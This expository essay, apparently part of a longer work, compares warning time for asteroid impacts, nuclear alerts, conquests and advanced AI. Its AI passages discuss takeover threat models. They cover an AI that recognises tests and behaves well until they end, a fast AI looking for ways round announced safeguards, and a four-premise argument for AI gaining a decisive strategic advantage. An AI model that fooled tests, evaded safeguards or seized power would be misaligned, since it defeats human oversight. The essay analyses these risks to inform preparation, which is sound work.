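A push one year before impact has to change the asteroid's speed by 6.7 centimetres a second to shift it by the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. Ten years before impact, a change of 0.67 centimetres a second is enough.

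Real cases differ from the simple rule by a factor of up to about two. The Earth's gravity bends passing asteroids inwards, which makes the planet a target about 1.4 times as wide, according to *Impact Deflection of Potentially Hazardous Asteroids Using Current Launch Vehicles* (Koenig and Chyba, 2007). That raises the required push to about 9 centimetres a second with one year left. But many dangerous asteroids have oval orbits, and a push does more when the asteroid is moving fast. In the fuller formula in *Asteroid Deflection Theory* (Izzo, Olympio and Yam, 2009), the 3 becomes a 6 for an asteroid whose average distance from the Sun is one and a half times the Earth's, if it is pushed as it crosses the Earth's orbit. This probably explains why the National Academies' *Mitigation*, an American committee's review of the options, gives a shift of 15,000 kilometres over ten years for a push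 of 1 centimetre a second, while the simple rule gives about 9,500.

In September 2022 NASA tested the method by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that circles a larger one, Didymos. Cheng, Agrusa and Barbee (2023), in *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos*, found that the crash slowed Dimorphos by 2.7 millimetres a second. That was roughly 1.5 per cent of its orbital speed of about 17 centimetres a second. By the rule, its orbital period should have become about 4.6 per cent shorter. The period was 11 hours and 55 minutes before the crash, and it fell by 33 minutes, or 4.6 per cent.

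A lone asteroid that lost that much speed in its orbit round the Sun would take about 25 years to shift by one Earth radius. DART changed Dimorphos's path round the Sun much less, because Dimorphos is bound to the far heavier Didymos. In *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection*, Makadia, Chesley and colleagues (2026) measured a change of 11.7 millionths of a metre a second in the pair's speed, which would take more than 5,000 years to shift the pair by one Earth radius.

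The table assumes that engineers need five years to build a spacecraft and fly it to an asteroid like Dimorphos. It shows how large a push the asteroid would then need, and how many crashes like DART's that would take.

| Years of warning | Years left after the push | Speed change needed | Crashes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 6.7 cm/s | 25 |
| 7 | 2 | 3.4 cm/s | 13 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.3 cm/s | 5 |
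| 15 | 10 | 0.67 cm/s | 3 |
| 30 | 25 | 0.27 cm/s | 1 |

An extra year of warning is most useful to people who only just have enough time. With less than five years' warning, the spacecraft arrives too late. A seventh year halves the task, but a thirty-first would reduce it by only 4 per cent.

Time saved in preparation is worth as much as extra warning time. If design takes two of the five years, engineers at k = 100 would finish it in about a week. With six years' warning, they would then have almost three years left after the push instead of one. Preparing in advance can also save time, without faster minds. The National Academies' committee thought it would be very hard to get a nuclear device ready for launch against an asteroid in less than a year. It estimated that designing and testing the critical parts beforehand might cut the delay as much as 100-fold, to less than four days.

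Some methods need far more warning than others. A gravity tractor is a spacecraft that hovers beside an asteroid and pulls it off course with its weak gravity. The committee thought this method could deflect an asteroid 100 metres wide, but only with about four decades' notice. With ten years' notice, an urgent programme of ten launches might deflect an asteroid half a kilometre wide by hitting it. With only days or weeks, people can do little except leave the area. The committee also warned that very long notice might lead to political indecision, since the orbit is then less certain and acting seems less urgent.

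Engineers also need to know how an asteroid will respond to being hit. Debris flying off Dimorphos added to the push, making it between 2.2 and 4.9 times as strong as the spacecraft's impact alone. The range is wide because nobody had measured the asteroid's mass. The European spacecraft Hera has now reached Dimorphos to measure it, and Hera's team presented its first findings on 25 November, according to Military Aerospace's *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026).

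### The changing forecast for 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres wide, on 27 December 2024. Monitoring centres soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032, almost eight years later. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probability had passed 1 per cent by late January, and that on 29 January the International Asteroid Warning Network, which coordinates observatories, issued its first notice of a possible impact. The asteroid was already fading as it moved away. A full moon then stopped observations for about a week in February, after which only larger telescopes could see it.

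The probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 3.1 per cent, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all*. By the end of February, data from some of the world's largest telescopes had ruled out an Earth impact, but the probability that it would hit the Moon later reached 4.3 per cent.

De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, used the James Webb Space Telescope to photograph the asteroid twice in February 2026, when it was far too faint for any telescope on the ground. The new measurements made the prediction 32 times more precise and showed that the asteroid will miss the Moon in 2032, passing about 22,900 kilometres from its centre. NASA (2026) pointed out that astronomers' knowledge of the orbit had improved but the orbit itself had not changed.

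The probability of an impact can rise even for an asteroid that is going to miss. Before February 2026, the asteroid's best estimated position on the day was almost 10,000 kilometres from the middle of the zone where it would hit the Moon. That zone was 2,630 kilometres long, and the estimate had an uncertainty of 23,000 kilometres, which on a bell curve gives an impact probability of about 4 per cent. If new observations had halved the uncertainty without moving the estimate, the probability would have risen to about 6 per cent, because the Moon would have filled more of the remaining range. Instead, the estimate moved 11,600 kilometres further from the Moon and the uncertainty shrank to 720 kilometres.

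Astronomers on the ground could not have observed the asteroid again until 2028. The paper *2024 YR4* (2026), which searches old telescope images for earlier sightings, calls that too late to prepare a deflection mission. If the asteroid had been heading for the Earth and a mission took five years, confirming the threat in February 2026 instead would have left nearly two years for a push to take effect.

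Old images can also provide an answer quickly. In 2004 the estimated probability that the much larger asteroid Apophis would hit Earth in 2029 rose to almost 3 per cent. Within days, astronomers found Apophis in images taken three months before its discovery, which ruled out the impact.

Governments might have to start building a deflection spacecraft before they know whether they need it. Suppose a mission costs $1 billion and an impact would do $100 billion of damage. If the chance of impact is 3 per cent, the expected damage is $3 billion, so it is worth starting if waiting would make deflection impossible. In 97 cases out of 100 the mission would prove unnecessary, but only the money would be lost. A false alarm about an attack by another country can do far more harm.

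### Minutes under nuclear alert

The explosion over Chelyabinsk released about as much energy as 450,000 tonnes of TNT, some 30 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb, near one of Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories. Harris and colleagues point out that if the morning had been cloudy, people might have mistaken the flash, blast and smoke for an attack. American satellites recorded the flash but did not report it automatically, because it lacked the characteristics of a nuclear weapon.

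A missile launched from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take 10 or 15. Officers first have to detect the launch, check it and brief the president, which by common estimates leaves the president perhaps six to ten minutes to decide whether to fire back. If the president waits too long, the attack may destroy missiles on the ground and kill the people who could order their launch, but firing at once would start a nuclear war if the warning were false.

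On 9 November 1979, screens at four American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack under way. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board. Officers contacted the radar and satellite operators, who had detected no missiles. Someone had fed data from a training exercise into the live warning system. The agreement between the four centres was very weak evidence of an attack, because they were all receiving the same false data.

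Checking matters because real attacks are rare. If the sensors give one false alarm a year, and the chance of a real attack in any year is one in a thousand, the first alarm is almost certainly false. Suppose each further check takes four minutes, always confirms a real attack, and wrongly confirms one false alarm in a hundred.

| Checks that confirm the attack | Minutes used | Chance that the attack is real |
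|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 4 | 9% |
| 2 | 8 | 91% |
| 3 | 12 | 99.9% |

A president with six minutes has time for only one check, and should still think the alarm is probably false even if that check confirms it. Ten minutes allows two checks, but a president who acted after both confirmed the alarm would still start a war by mistake in one case out of eleven. These figures assume that the checks fail independently. If one fault can make all of them wrong, as it did at the four command centres, the second and third checks add nothing.

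A faster mind would gain less from these minutes than its subjective time suggests. At k = 100, six minutes is ten hours of thought, which might be enough to notice that the attack on the screens matched a training exercise. But thinking faster doesn't help radar detect a missile before it rises above the horizon, and if a check depends on that detection, the president has to wait. Automatic retaliation would remove the need for a quick decision, but false alarms would still occur.

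Countries can instead make a quick decision unnecessary. In the late 1950s the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that deterrence requires forces that can survive an attack and then strike back. Submarines hidden at sea are the main example. If enough of them would survive to retaliate, the president can ignore a warning until bombs explode, and the enemy has less reason to attack. In Britain, each new prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government is destroyed, and has days instead of minutes to decide.

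Such forces don't remove the pressure completely. Missiles in fixed silos remain vulnerable, so some advisers may still urge a president to use them before losing them. The submarines have to stay hidden and receive orders, and an enemy with better sensors might one day find them. An enemy also responds to preparations. If one country moves its bombers to safer airfields during a crisis, the other may conclude that an attack is coming and put its own missiles on alert, leaving both with less time.

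### Waiting for a stronger intelligence

In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell compared the development of advanced AI to a message announcing that aliens are on their way. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a newspaper article about a new film, they imagined a superior civilisation writing to say that it would arrive in a few decades, and humanity replying that it should call on arrival and that the lights would be on. They thought people were treating AI in much the same way, with little serious research on its dangers outside a few non-profit institutes. By 2026 the leading AI companies also had safety researchers.

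Russell gave the joke a different ending in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The aliens email to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. A TIME profile quotes him as saying that humanity "returned to the office" in March 2023, when more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments.

These stories illustrate that an event decades away can call for work now, but they don't show what work to do. The economist Tyler Cowen asked readers which of their decisions would change if non-hostile but very disruptive aliens were due within ten years. One reply, The Common Reader's *A simple question about space aliens*, suggests learning useful skills, buying gold and perhaps moving to Singapore. These steps are sensible for someone who expects upheaval and can't influence it, but they wouldn't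 make the visit go better.

People concerned with AI safety have also treated the question as one of diplomacy. They suppose that aliens with extremely fast minds and weapons that could destroy the Earth will arrive in ten years. Humanity could look for something to trade, find out what the aliens value and appeal to it, propose basic rules that any species could accept, or fight and presumably lose. In one version, they consider how an emu should negotiate with people who are about to hunt it.

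An emu, like the plants in Critch's comparison, can't prepare for what is coming. People could use the time before a powerful AI exists to decide which systems to keep out of its reach, or what to offer it in return for cooperation. But they can't make an agreement with an AI that doesn't exist yet, and a later system might not honor an earlier system's promise.

The comparison with aliens is also misleading about the value of a warning, because people could not change the aliens' aims but can try to shape an AI system's aims by training it before they have to deal with it. If the training works, there will be less need for the kind of diplomacy that aliens would require. But if it fails, the builders may wrongly believe they understand the system and prepare less than they would for aliens, even though it is just as strange to them.

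The aliens have also announced when they will arrive, while nobody knows when a much stronger AI will. If it is equally likely to arrive in 5 years or in 25, the average is 15 years, but a plan that takes 10 years has only a 50 per cent chance of being ready in time. It makes sense to start with both the measures that would be useful within five years and the longest projects, because time lost on the long projects can't be made up later.

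The date also depends partly on people's choices. Governments and companies could delay AI by building fewer data centres or by testing each system for longer before they build the next. An extra year gained this way may be more useful than a year of earlier notice, because researchers near the end of the period can study systems that resemble the one they are worried about, whereas those who started in 2014 had to guess what it would be like. With an asteroid, by contrast, the early years matter most because the effect of a push grows over time. But delaying AI would postpone its benefits, and another company or country may overtake one that waits alone.

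Weaker AI systems come before stronger ones, so researchers can study how they fail and test safeguards on them, which they can't do with a weaker version of the alien fleet. DART similarly tested deflection on Dimorphos, an asteroid that threatened nobody. That test is informative because a dangerous asteroid would obey the same laws of motion. A stronger AI, however, might differ from weaker ones in ways that make earlier tests misleading, for example by recognising a test and behaving well until it is over.

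Unlike preparing for an asteroid, preparing for AI can also bring its arrival closer. Russell did foundational work on AI and co-wrote its standard textbook before turning to its risks. TIME wrote that he spent the first half of his career "hastening the arrival of the metaphorical aliens". Research that makes AI more reliable can also make it more profitable, and so attract more investment. Suppose people expect AI in 20 years, and a research programme would double their rate of preparation but bring AI forward to 12 years from now. They would then have the equivalent of 24 years of preparation instead of 20. If the programme brought AI forward to 9 years from now, they would have the equivalent of only 18.

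The other side can also use the warning time. Aliens who spend 30 years on the voyage at k = 100 have 3,000 subjective years to plan. An AI that doesn't exist yet can't plan at all, which gives people a considerable advantage until a fast system with aims of its own is running. If a government then announces that a new safeguard will take effect in a year, a mind at k = 100 has a subjective century to look for a way round it, while the safeguard's designers have a year, unless they have equally fast help that they can trust.

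Long public notice is risky for safeguards that rely on surprise, such as a hidden test of how a system behaves when it believes nobody is watching. It does less harm to measures that work even when an opponent understands them. Good encryption, for instance, protects a message even from people who know how the method works.

### Whether institutions can use the time

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that advanced AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade, and that governments would struggle to keep up. To illustrate the pace, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. People walk on the Moon in 1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, begins in late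 1928 and lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, has less than an hour to persuade his captain, who wrongly believes that war has begun, not to fire a nuclear torpedo.

Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the American discussions during the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". The president and his advisers deliberated in secret for about six days before announcing a naval blockade. Several of them had at first favoured bombing the missile sites, and the change of mind during the week supports Robert Kennedy's claim, though it is one participant's judgement of a decision nobody had to make. A group that thought and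 talked ten times faster could have completed the same deliberation in about 14 hours.

If everything had happened ten times faster, including people's thoughts and conversations, history would have taken the same course. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up but people and their institutions don't. They suggest imagining that the past century's technology arrived when it did, but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have had a tenth of the time to understand and respond to each development.

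The compressed crisis is more useful as an illustration than as a forecast. Faster research would not have made Soviet ships cross the Atlantic in a tenth of the time, and Kennedy chose a blockade partly because it gave the Soviet government time to reconsider. Many crises would still last as long as they do now, but more of them would probably happen at once. Suppose a parliament can deal properly with one major new technology a year. If ten appear each year, 90 will be waiting after a decade. Some of these might not matter, but the parliament would need time to find out which ones.

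AI could speed up decisions as well as invention. Fast advisers could summarise evidence, draft laws, predict how rivals would react and compare hundreds of options overnight. At k = 100, Kennedy's advisers could have done six days' thinking about the Cuban crisis in an hour and a half. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that superintelligent advisers might help significantly, but they think the speed of human brains and the fixed schedules of institutions would still slow decisions down.

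Amdahl's law applies to decisions too, so the speedup from AI is limited by how much of the work people keep. Suppose a new law takes 100 days, with 60 spent on research and drafting and 40 on reading, consultation and voting. If AI does the research and drafting 100 times faster, the whole process is only about two and a half times as fast. If technology is moving ten times as fast as before, the parliament still falls behind. To keep up, it would have to cut the human part from 40 days to about nine.

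It could do that by consulting fewer people or leaving more decisions to machines, but either would remove some of the checks the 40 days provided. Losing some checks may be acceptable when a mistake is easy to reverse, but it is harder to justify when deciding how much power to give AI, because the advisers may have a stake in the answer and the people relying on them have little time to notice a bias.

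Some of the 40 days' work can be done earlier, when there is less pressure. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose working now on protections against concentrated power, on rules for AI systems that might deserve rights, and on removing legal obstacles that would stop governments from using AI advice. They also want people to build AI decision-making tools before the rapid change begins. This work may go out of date, as laws written for one technology often do when another replaces it, but it leaves fewer questions to settle in a hurry.

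The response to the asteroid 2024 YR4 shows that institutions can use a quiet period to prepare for a hazard. The United Nations had authorised the asteroid warning network more than a decade earlier, when no particular asteroid posed a threat. The network had already set a 1 per cent threshold for issuing a notice, so when the probability of impact passed it in January 2025, nobody had to argue about whether to act. Observatories shared out time on the largest telescopes, and within about a month they had ruled out an impact with the Earth.

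The threshold worked because astronomers everywhere calculate an asteroid's orbit in much the same way and get nearly the same answer. Forecasters have no such method for predicting when a stronger AI will arrive, so a similar rule would have to depend on something people can measure, such as whether a system can do certain research without help. Governments would have to agree on that test while still disagreeing about when a stronger AI will arrive.

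## Conquests and the time societies had to adapt

No society has yet faced a stronger intelligence, but many have faced a stronger society, and some had much longer than others to learn how to deal with it. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo examines three of the worst cases. He argues that in the early sixteenth century, small groups of Spaniards and Portuguese took over large populations within years, although their technology, experience and diplomacy were not enormously better than their opponents'. He concludes that an AI might take over without godlike powers.

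### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men. The Mexica, who led the Aztec empire, lived in Tenochtitlán, an island city of perhaps 200,000 people. Cortés entered it as a guest in November and later took the ruler, Moctezuma, prisoner. On 30 June 1520 the Mexica drove the Spaniards out, killing hundreds. Cortés returned with a far larger army, besieged the city from May 1521 and took it on 13 August, 28 months after he landed.

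Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, finds little evidence that the Mexica ever seriously took the Spaniards for gods. Moctezuma had some warning of their arrival. He had the sea watched after a Spanish ship was first sighted in 1517. When Cortés landed, Moctezuma sent painters to record the numbers of men, horses and boats, and messengers followed the march inland. But the priests and sages he asked to search their libraries found nothing about who the strangers were. The Spaniards had been in the Caribbean since 1492, and news travelled quickly among Europeans. In July 1520, a year before Tenochtitlán fell, the artist Albrecht Dürer was admiring Aztec art in Brussels.

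Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he ambushed the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca, in Peru, on 16 November 1532, according to Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest*. James Blake Wiener puts the empire's population at 10 million in his introduction to an interview with Kim MacQuarrie, author of *The Last Days of the Incas*. The Spaniards held the capital, Cuzco, within a year of the ambush, though a guerrilla war continued for decades.

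The Incas had more than four years' notice. According to PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas*, the governor of Tumbes, a port the Spaniards had reached, sent runners to Atahualpa's father, Huayna Capac, in the spring of 1528. But *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, a follow-up by Kokotajlo that relies on a nineteenth-century history, reports that the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs, whereas Pizarro had questioned Cortés in person.

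Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, captured Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515. His opponents had cannon, and rulers in India had known of the Portuguese since Vasco da Gama arrived in 1498. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513, and the Portuguese never fully closed the Red Sea route, although Kokotajlo writes that by 1513 Afonso had completed a plan to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He also conquered ports, which a fleet can supply and defend, rather than the empires behind them. His case therefore supports the argument less strongly than the other two do.

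### Disease and civil war

Smallpox reached Mexico with another Spanish expedition in April or May 1520 and spread to Tenochtitlán that autumn, as McCaa (1994) recounts in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*. It killed many experienced commanders and Cuitláhuac, the ruler who had driven the Spaniards out, after he had been in power for only 80 days. It also killed leaders among Cortés's allies. One conquistador thought that more than a quarter of the population died. McCaa favours a death rate well above Europe's but below half, and rejects the historian Francis Brooks's argument that the outbreak was mild.

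Several readers told Kokotajlo that disease, not skill, explained the conquests. He answered that even if disease had cut the defenders' strength by 90 per cent, the invaders would still have beaten a population a thousand times their size, instead of ten thousand times. Matthew Barnett, one of the readers, objected that when a society loses most of its people, its strength falls by more than its population does, because its chain of command collapses. McCaa's mortality estimates for 1520 are much lower than 90 per cent, which supports Kokotajlo's argument, but a new ruler and his commanders died months before a siege, which is the kind of damage Barnett meant.

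Kokotajlo also replied that Cortés had ruled Mexico for months before smallpox arrived. Townsend doubts this. Cortés needed to tell his king that Moctezuma had submitted early and willingly, since that would make the later war a lawful response to rebellion. Townsend thinks Cortés probably seized Moctezuma only around April 1520, when the rival expedition landed, and until then was a guest who depended on his hosts for food.

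In Peru, Huayna Capac died in an epidemic, and his sons Huascar and Atahualpa fought over the succession. Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro arrived. Most accounts attribute the epidemic to smallpox that had spread ahead of the Spaniards, but *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) questions this. The Interamerican Institute has revived an older diagnosis of bartonellosis, an infection found in the Andes. If that is right, Europeans did not cause the civil war, and Pizarro was lucky in his timing. Kokotajlo answers that civil wars are common, so an invader doesn't need extraordinary luck to find one.

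### Allies and failed expeditions

The historian Matthew Restall points out in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that less than 1 per cent of the people who attacked Tenochtitlán were Spaniards. Most of the attackers were Nahuas, who spoke the same language as the Mexica, and many had been subjects of the empire. Navarrete (2021), in *La guerra según los indígenas conquistadores*, describes a shifting coalition of independent armies that shared only their alliance with the Spaniards. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books and concludes that the question "how did a few Spaniards defeat an empire?" is misleading.

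In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo accepts that about 98 per cent of Cortés's army was native, and uses this to argue that conquest is largely diplomacy, in which each victory wins allies for the next battle. That is a reasonable reply, but it changes the claim. Cortés showed that a small force can end up in control of a coalition large enough to defeat an empire, not that it can defeat one by itself.

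Townsend attributes the Spaniards' hold over their allies to technology, especially the ships that kept bringing more men and weapons. In the summer of 1521 the Mexica captured and executed dozens of Spaniards, and tens of thousands of allies went home but returned in July. Restall links their return to the defenders' retreat, while Townsend notes that in Cortés's account it follows the arrival of another ship with powder and crossbows.

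Restall adds that when the city fell, the native states of Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco were better placed than the thousand Spaniards to control the region, and that campaigns continued for another 26 years. Kokotajlo replies that the "window of opportunity" for resistance is what matters. In his view, people have lost once they can no longer realistically expel the invaders, even if the worst consequences take a century to arrive.

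Another objection is that Kokotajlo chose successful cases. He says he expected to find a third conqueror like Cortés and Pizarro, searched, and found Afonso. But anyone who searches history for successful conquerors will find some, so this is a weak test. He also argues that the Americas had no other empires as large as the Aztec and Inca empires, and that most failed expeditions found little and starved.

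The Spaniards failed to conquer the Mapuche of southern Chile for different reasons. In 1553 the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia. Their leader, Lautaro, had been Valdivia's servant and had learned how the Spaniards used horses. Around 1600 the Mapuche destroyed the Spanish towns south of the Biobío river, and they kept most of that land until the nineteenth century. They too suffered from European diseases, but they had decades to learn, and they had no emperor for the Spaniards to capture.

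### What the Mexica did with eleven months

After driving Cortés out, the Mexica had almost eleven months before the siege. According to *The Reconquest of Mexico* (Fitch, 2004), they rebuilt their city and put a wall around it. Townsend describes how they made extra-long spears to use against horsemen, steered their canoes in zigzags to avoid gunfire and lured two Spanish boats into shallow water. They also captured a cannon, but sank it in the lake because they had no powder or trained gunners.

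They were not prepared for Cortés's thirteen brigantines, small sailing ships with cannon. His men built the ships in pieces, carried them overland and launched them on the lake, where the ships cut off the city's food. Cortés had used the same eleven months to prepare, while other ships brought him men, horses and supplies. By late April 1521 he had about 900 Spaniards, 86 of them on horseback. The delay gave both sides time to prepare, but only the Spaniards could get reinforcements from overseas, and smallpox struck the city during this period.

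The Incas learned quickly too, though only after losing their ruler and capital. Dyck notes that during later fighting they captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. In the rebellion that began in 1536, they wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco.

Townsend thinks Cortés or a later expedition was bound to win, because farming had begun thousands of years earlier in Eurasia and had given its peoples a long lead in technology. She rejects the suggestion that with better luck the Aztecs might have had a "Meiji era" of rapid reform, as Japan did from 1868. The Mexica could learn to fight cavalry in months, but they had no iron industry to build on.

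### Societies that had longer

Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy brought four warships to Japan in July 1853 and demanded that it open its ports. Dutch traders at Nagasaki had told the government about Britain's 1842 victory over China and warned it in 1852 that the Americans were coming. The domain of Saga had already used a Dutch book to build a furnace for casting iron cannon.

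Japan gave way in 1854 and later signed treaties that limited its control over tariffs and over foreigners accused of crimes. Dutch officers began teaching at a new Japanese naval school in 1855, and in 1860 a Japanese crew crossed the Pacific in a steamship with some American help. In 1868, less than 15 years after Perry's arrival, reformers overthrew the shogun's government. They replaced the domains with a central state, introduced conscription and built railways. Japan defeated Russia in 1905 and regained full control of its tariffs in 1911.

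The Māori of New Zealand had more time to adapt, but their British opponents came to settle. In about 1807 the northern tribe Ngāpuhi took a few muskets into battle and lost. One of its leaders, Hongi Hika, visited England in 1820, returned through Sydney with several hundred muskets, and devastated tribes that had few or none. Those tribes traded flax and food for guns, and by the early 1830s Ngāpuhi had lost most of its advantage.

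Māori also redesigned their fortified villages, or pā, with trenches and underground shelters against artillery. At Ōhaeawai in 1845 they repelled a British assault, killing or wounding about a hundred men. At Gate Pā in 1864 some 230 defenders survived a heavy bombardment and drove back troops from a force of about 1,700. Less than two months later, at Te Ranga, the British attacked before the trenches were finished and killed more than a hundred Māori.

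Britain could keep thousands of professional soldiers in the field, while Māori fighters had to go home to grow food. By about 1860 there were as many settlers as Māori. The colonial government confiscated more than a million hectares after the wars of the 1860s, and Māori lost most of their remaining land through sales and the courts.

Ethiopia had 11 years between Italy's occupation of the port of Massawa in 1885 and the battle of Adwa. Menelik II, who became emperor in 1889, bought rifles and cannon from European dealers and got thousands more from Italy, which hoped to make him a dependent ally. He signed a treaty with Italy in 1889 but renounced it when the Italian version turned out to make Ethiopia a protectorate. At Adwa, on 1 March 1896, perhaps 100,000 Ethiopians, most of them with firearms, routed an Italian army of about 17,000. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October.

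Menelik had bought modern weapons, but Ethiopia had not built the industry to produce them. In October 1935 Italy invaded again, with aircraft and poison gas, and took the capital in seven months.

| Society | Start | Test | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexica | Spanish ship sighted, 1517 | Siege of Tenochtitlán, 1521 | 4 | Conquered |
| Incas | Spaniards at Tumbes, 1528 | Fall of Cuzco, 1533 | 5 | Conquered, with resistance until 1572 |
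| Ethiopia | Italians at Massawa, 1885 | Adwa, 1896 | 11 | Independent until 1936 |
| Japan | Perry's arrival, 1853 | Meiji government, 1868 | 15 | Stayed independent |
| Māori | Muskets in battle, about 1807 | Ōhaeawai, 1845 | 38 | Won battles, later lost most of their land |

### Time or something else?

The table can't show that time made the difference, because the starting dates are open to argument and the society with the most years still lost its land. China also had more time to adapt than Japan did. It lost its first war with Britain in 1842, 11 years before Perry reached Japan, but still lost a war to Japan in 1895.

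Distance explains little, since Britain colonized New Zealand but not Japan, which is closer. Unity mattered more. Menelik persuaded rival Ethiopian lords to march together against Italy, whereas many of the Mexica's subjects joined Cortés. But Japan stayed independent through a civil war in 1868 and 1869, and the Mapuche benefited from having no central ruler.

Japan had lived with smallpox for centuries, so contact with the West did not bring a catastrophe like Mexico's. Ethiopia did suffer one when a cattle plague arrived in about 1888. The famine that followed may have killed a third of the population, yet Menelik won at Adwa four years after the famine ended. A society can therefore survive a disaster on this scale if it has time to recover before the decisive battle, but the Mexica did not have that time.

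Competition between foreign powers may have mattered as much as time. Menelik could buy weapons from Italy's rivals, and Japan could choose among Dutch, French and British teachers. The Western powers also mostly wanted to trade with Japan, not take its territory. The only foreign power the Mexica knew was the one attacking them. Twenty more years would have helped them much less if nobody had been willing to sell them iron and horses.

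The wars among Māori tribes come closest to isolating the effect of time. Ngāpuhi and its victims had similar societies, faced the same diseases and could trade with the same Europeans, but Ngāpuhi got large numbers of muskets a few years earlier. Those years were disastrous for its neighbours, and the danger fell once they had guns too. Ngāpuhi also had better access to visiting ships, so time was not the only difference.

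### What carries over to minds of different speed

In all these contests, people on both sides thought at about the same speed, so the speed ratio k was about 1. The contests are evidence about the value of time to adapt, but not about the effects of a speed ratio of 100. Pizarro's advantage over Atahualpa was knowledge rather than faster thinking. He knew how Cortés had captured an emperor, and Atahualpa had never heard of the capture.

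Some of this pattern should hold at any speed. Defenders need time to discover what they face, obtain what they lack and practise using it. Extra time helps them only if they can do all three. Attackers can also use the delay, as Cortés did.

If the Mexica had thought at k = 100, they would have had about 90 years of subjective time in their eleven months. They might have worked out how to stop cavalry and guessed that Cortés would build ships, but they would still have had no horses, gunpowder or immunity to smallpox.

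A faster-thinking attacker would make a bigger difference. Western weapons improved between 1853 and 1868, but slowly enough for Japan to narrow the gap by buying and copying them. If Western engineers had thought at k = 100, they would have had almost 1,500 subjective years in that period. Factories and tests would have slowed them down, but Japan would probably have been copying weapons that were already out of date. Japan could send students abroad to learn what Western engineers knew, but those students could not have learned to think a hundred times faster.

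## Whether a speed advantage would be decisive

Cortés and Pizarro thought no faster than the people they conquered. An AI might think much faster than its opponents, and some writers expect that this could let it, or whoever controls it, take over the world. The argument has four premises:

1. An AI can think far faster than its opponents, and at least as well.
2. It will therefore make better plans and invent better technology sooner.
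3. It can turn these into usable power before anyone responds.
4. Nobody can block it or deter it from using that power.

If all four premises are true, speed gives the AI a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world completely. Someone who thinks each premise is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should think there is about a 41 per cent chance that all four are true. But an AI could also gain such an advantage in other ways, such as by controlling far more resources than anyone else, so people would not be safe just because this argument failed.

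An AI or a group with a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) might not use it. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* points out that the holder might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of people to use such an advantage.

### Unaided people and people with AI

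The case for the first premise is that nothing in physics seems to rule it out. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that machine minds would never need to sleep and could copy themselves and share their experiences. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research at 100 times a person's pace, which together would do as much thinking as a million people. They write that even if this made AI research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year.

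An AI could keep a speed advantage even if its opponents have fast AIs too, because their decisions may still need human approval. Suppose a country under attack needs ten hours of analysis to choose a response, and its ministers need another two hours to approve it. An attacking AI that thinks 100 times as fast (k = 100) does the same analysis in six minutes and needs nobody's approval. If the country had an equally fast AI, its analysis would also take six minutes, but its ministers would still need two hours.

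| Defender | Time to choose a response | Compared with the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 12 hours | 120 times as long |
| People with an AI at k = 100 | 2 hours 6 minutes | 21 times as long |
| People with an AI at k = 50, who approved its response in advance | 12 minutes | Twice as long |
| People with an AI at k = 100, who approved its response in advance | 6 minutes | The same |

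If each side then needs two hours to move its aircraft, the attacker takes 2 hours 6 minutes in all. A side without AI takes 14 hours, and a side whose AI has to wait for the ministers takes about four.

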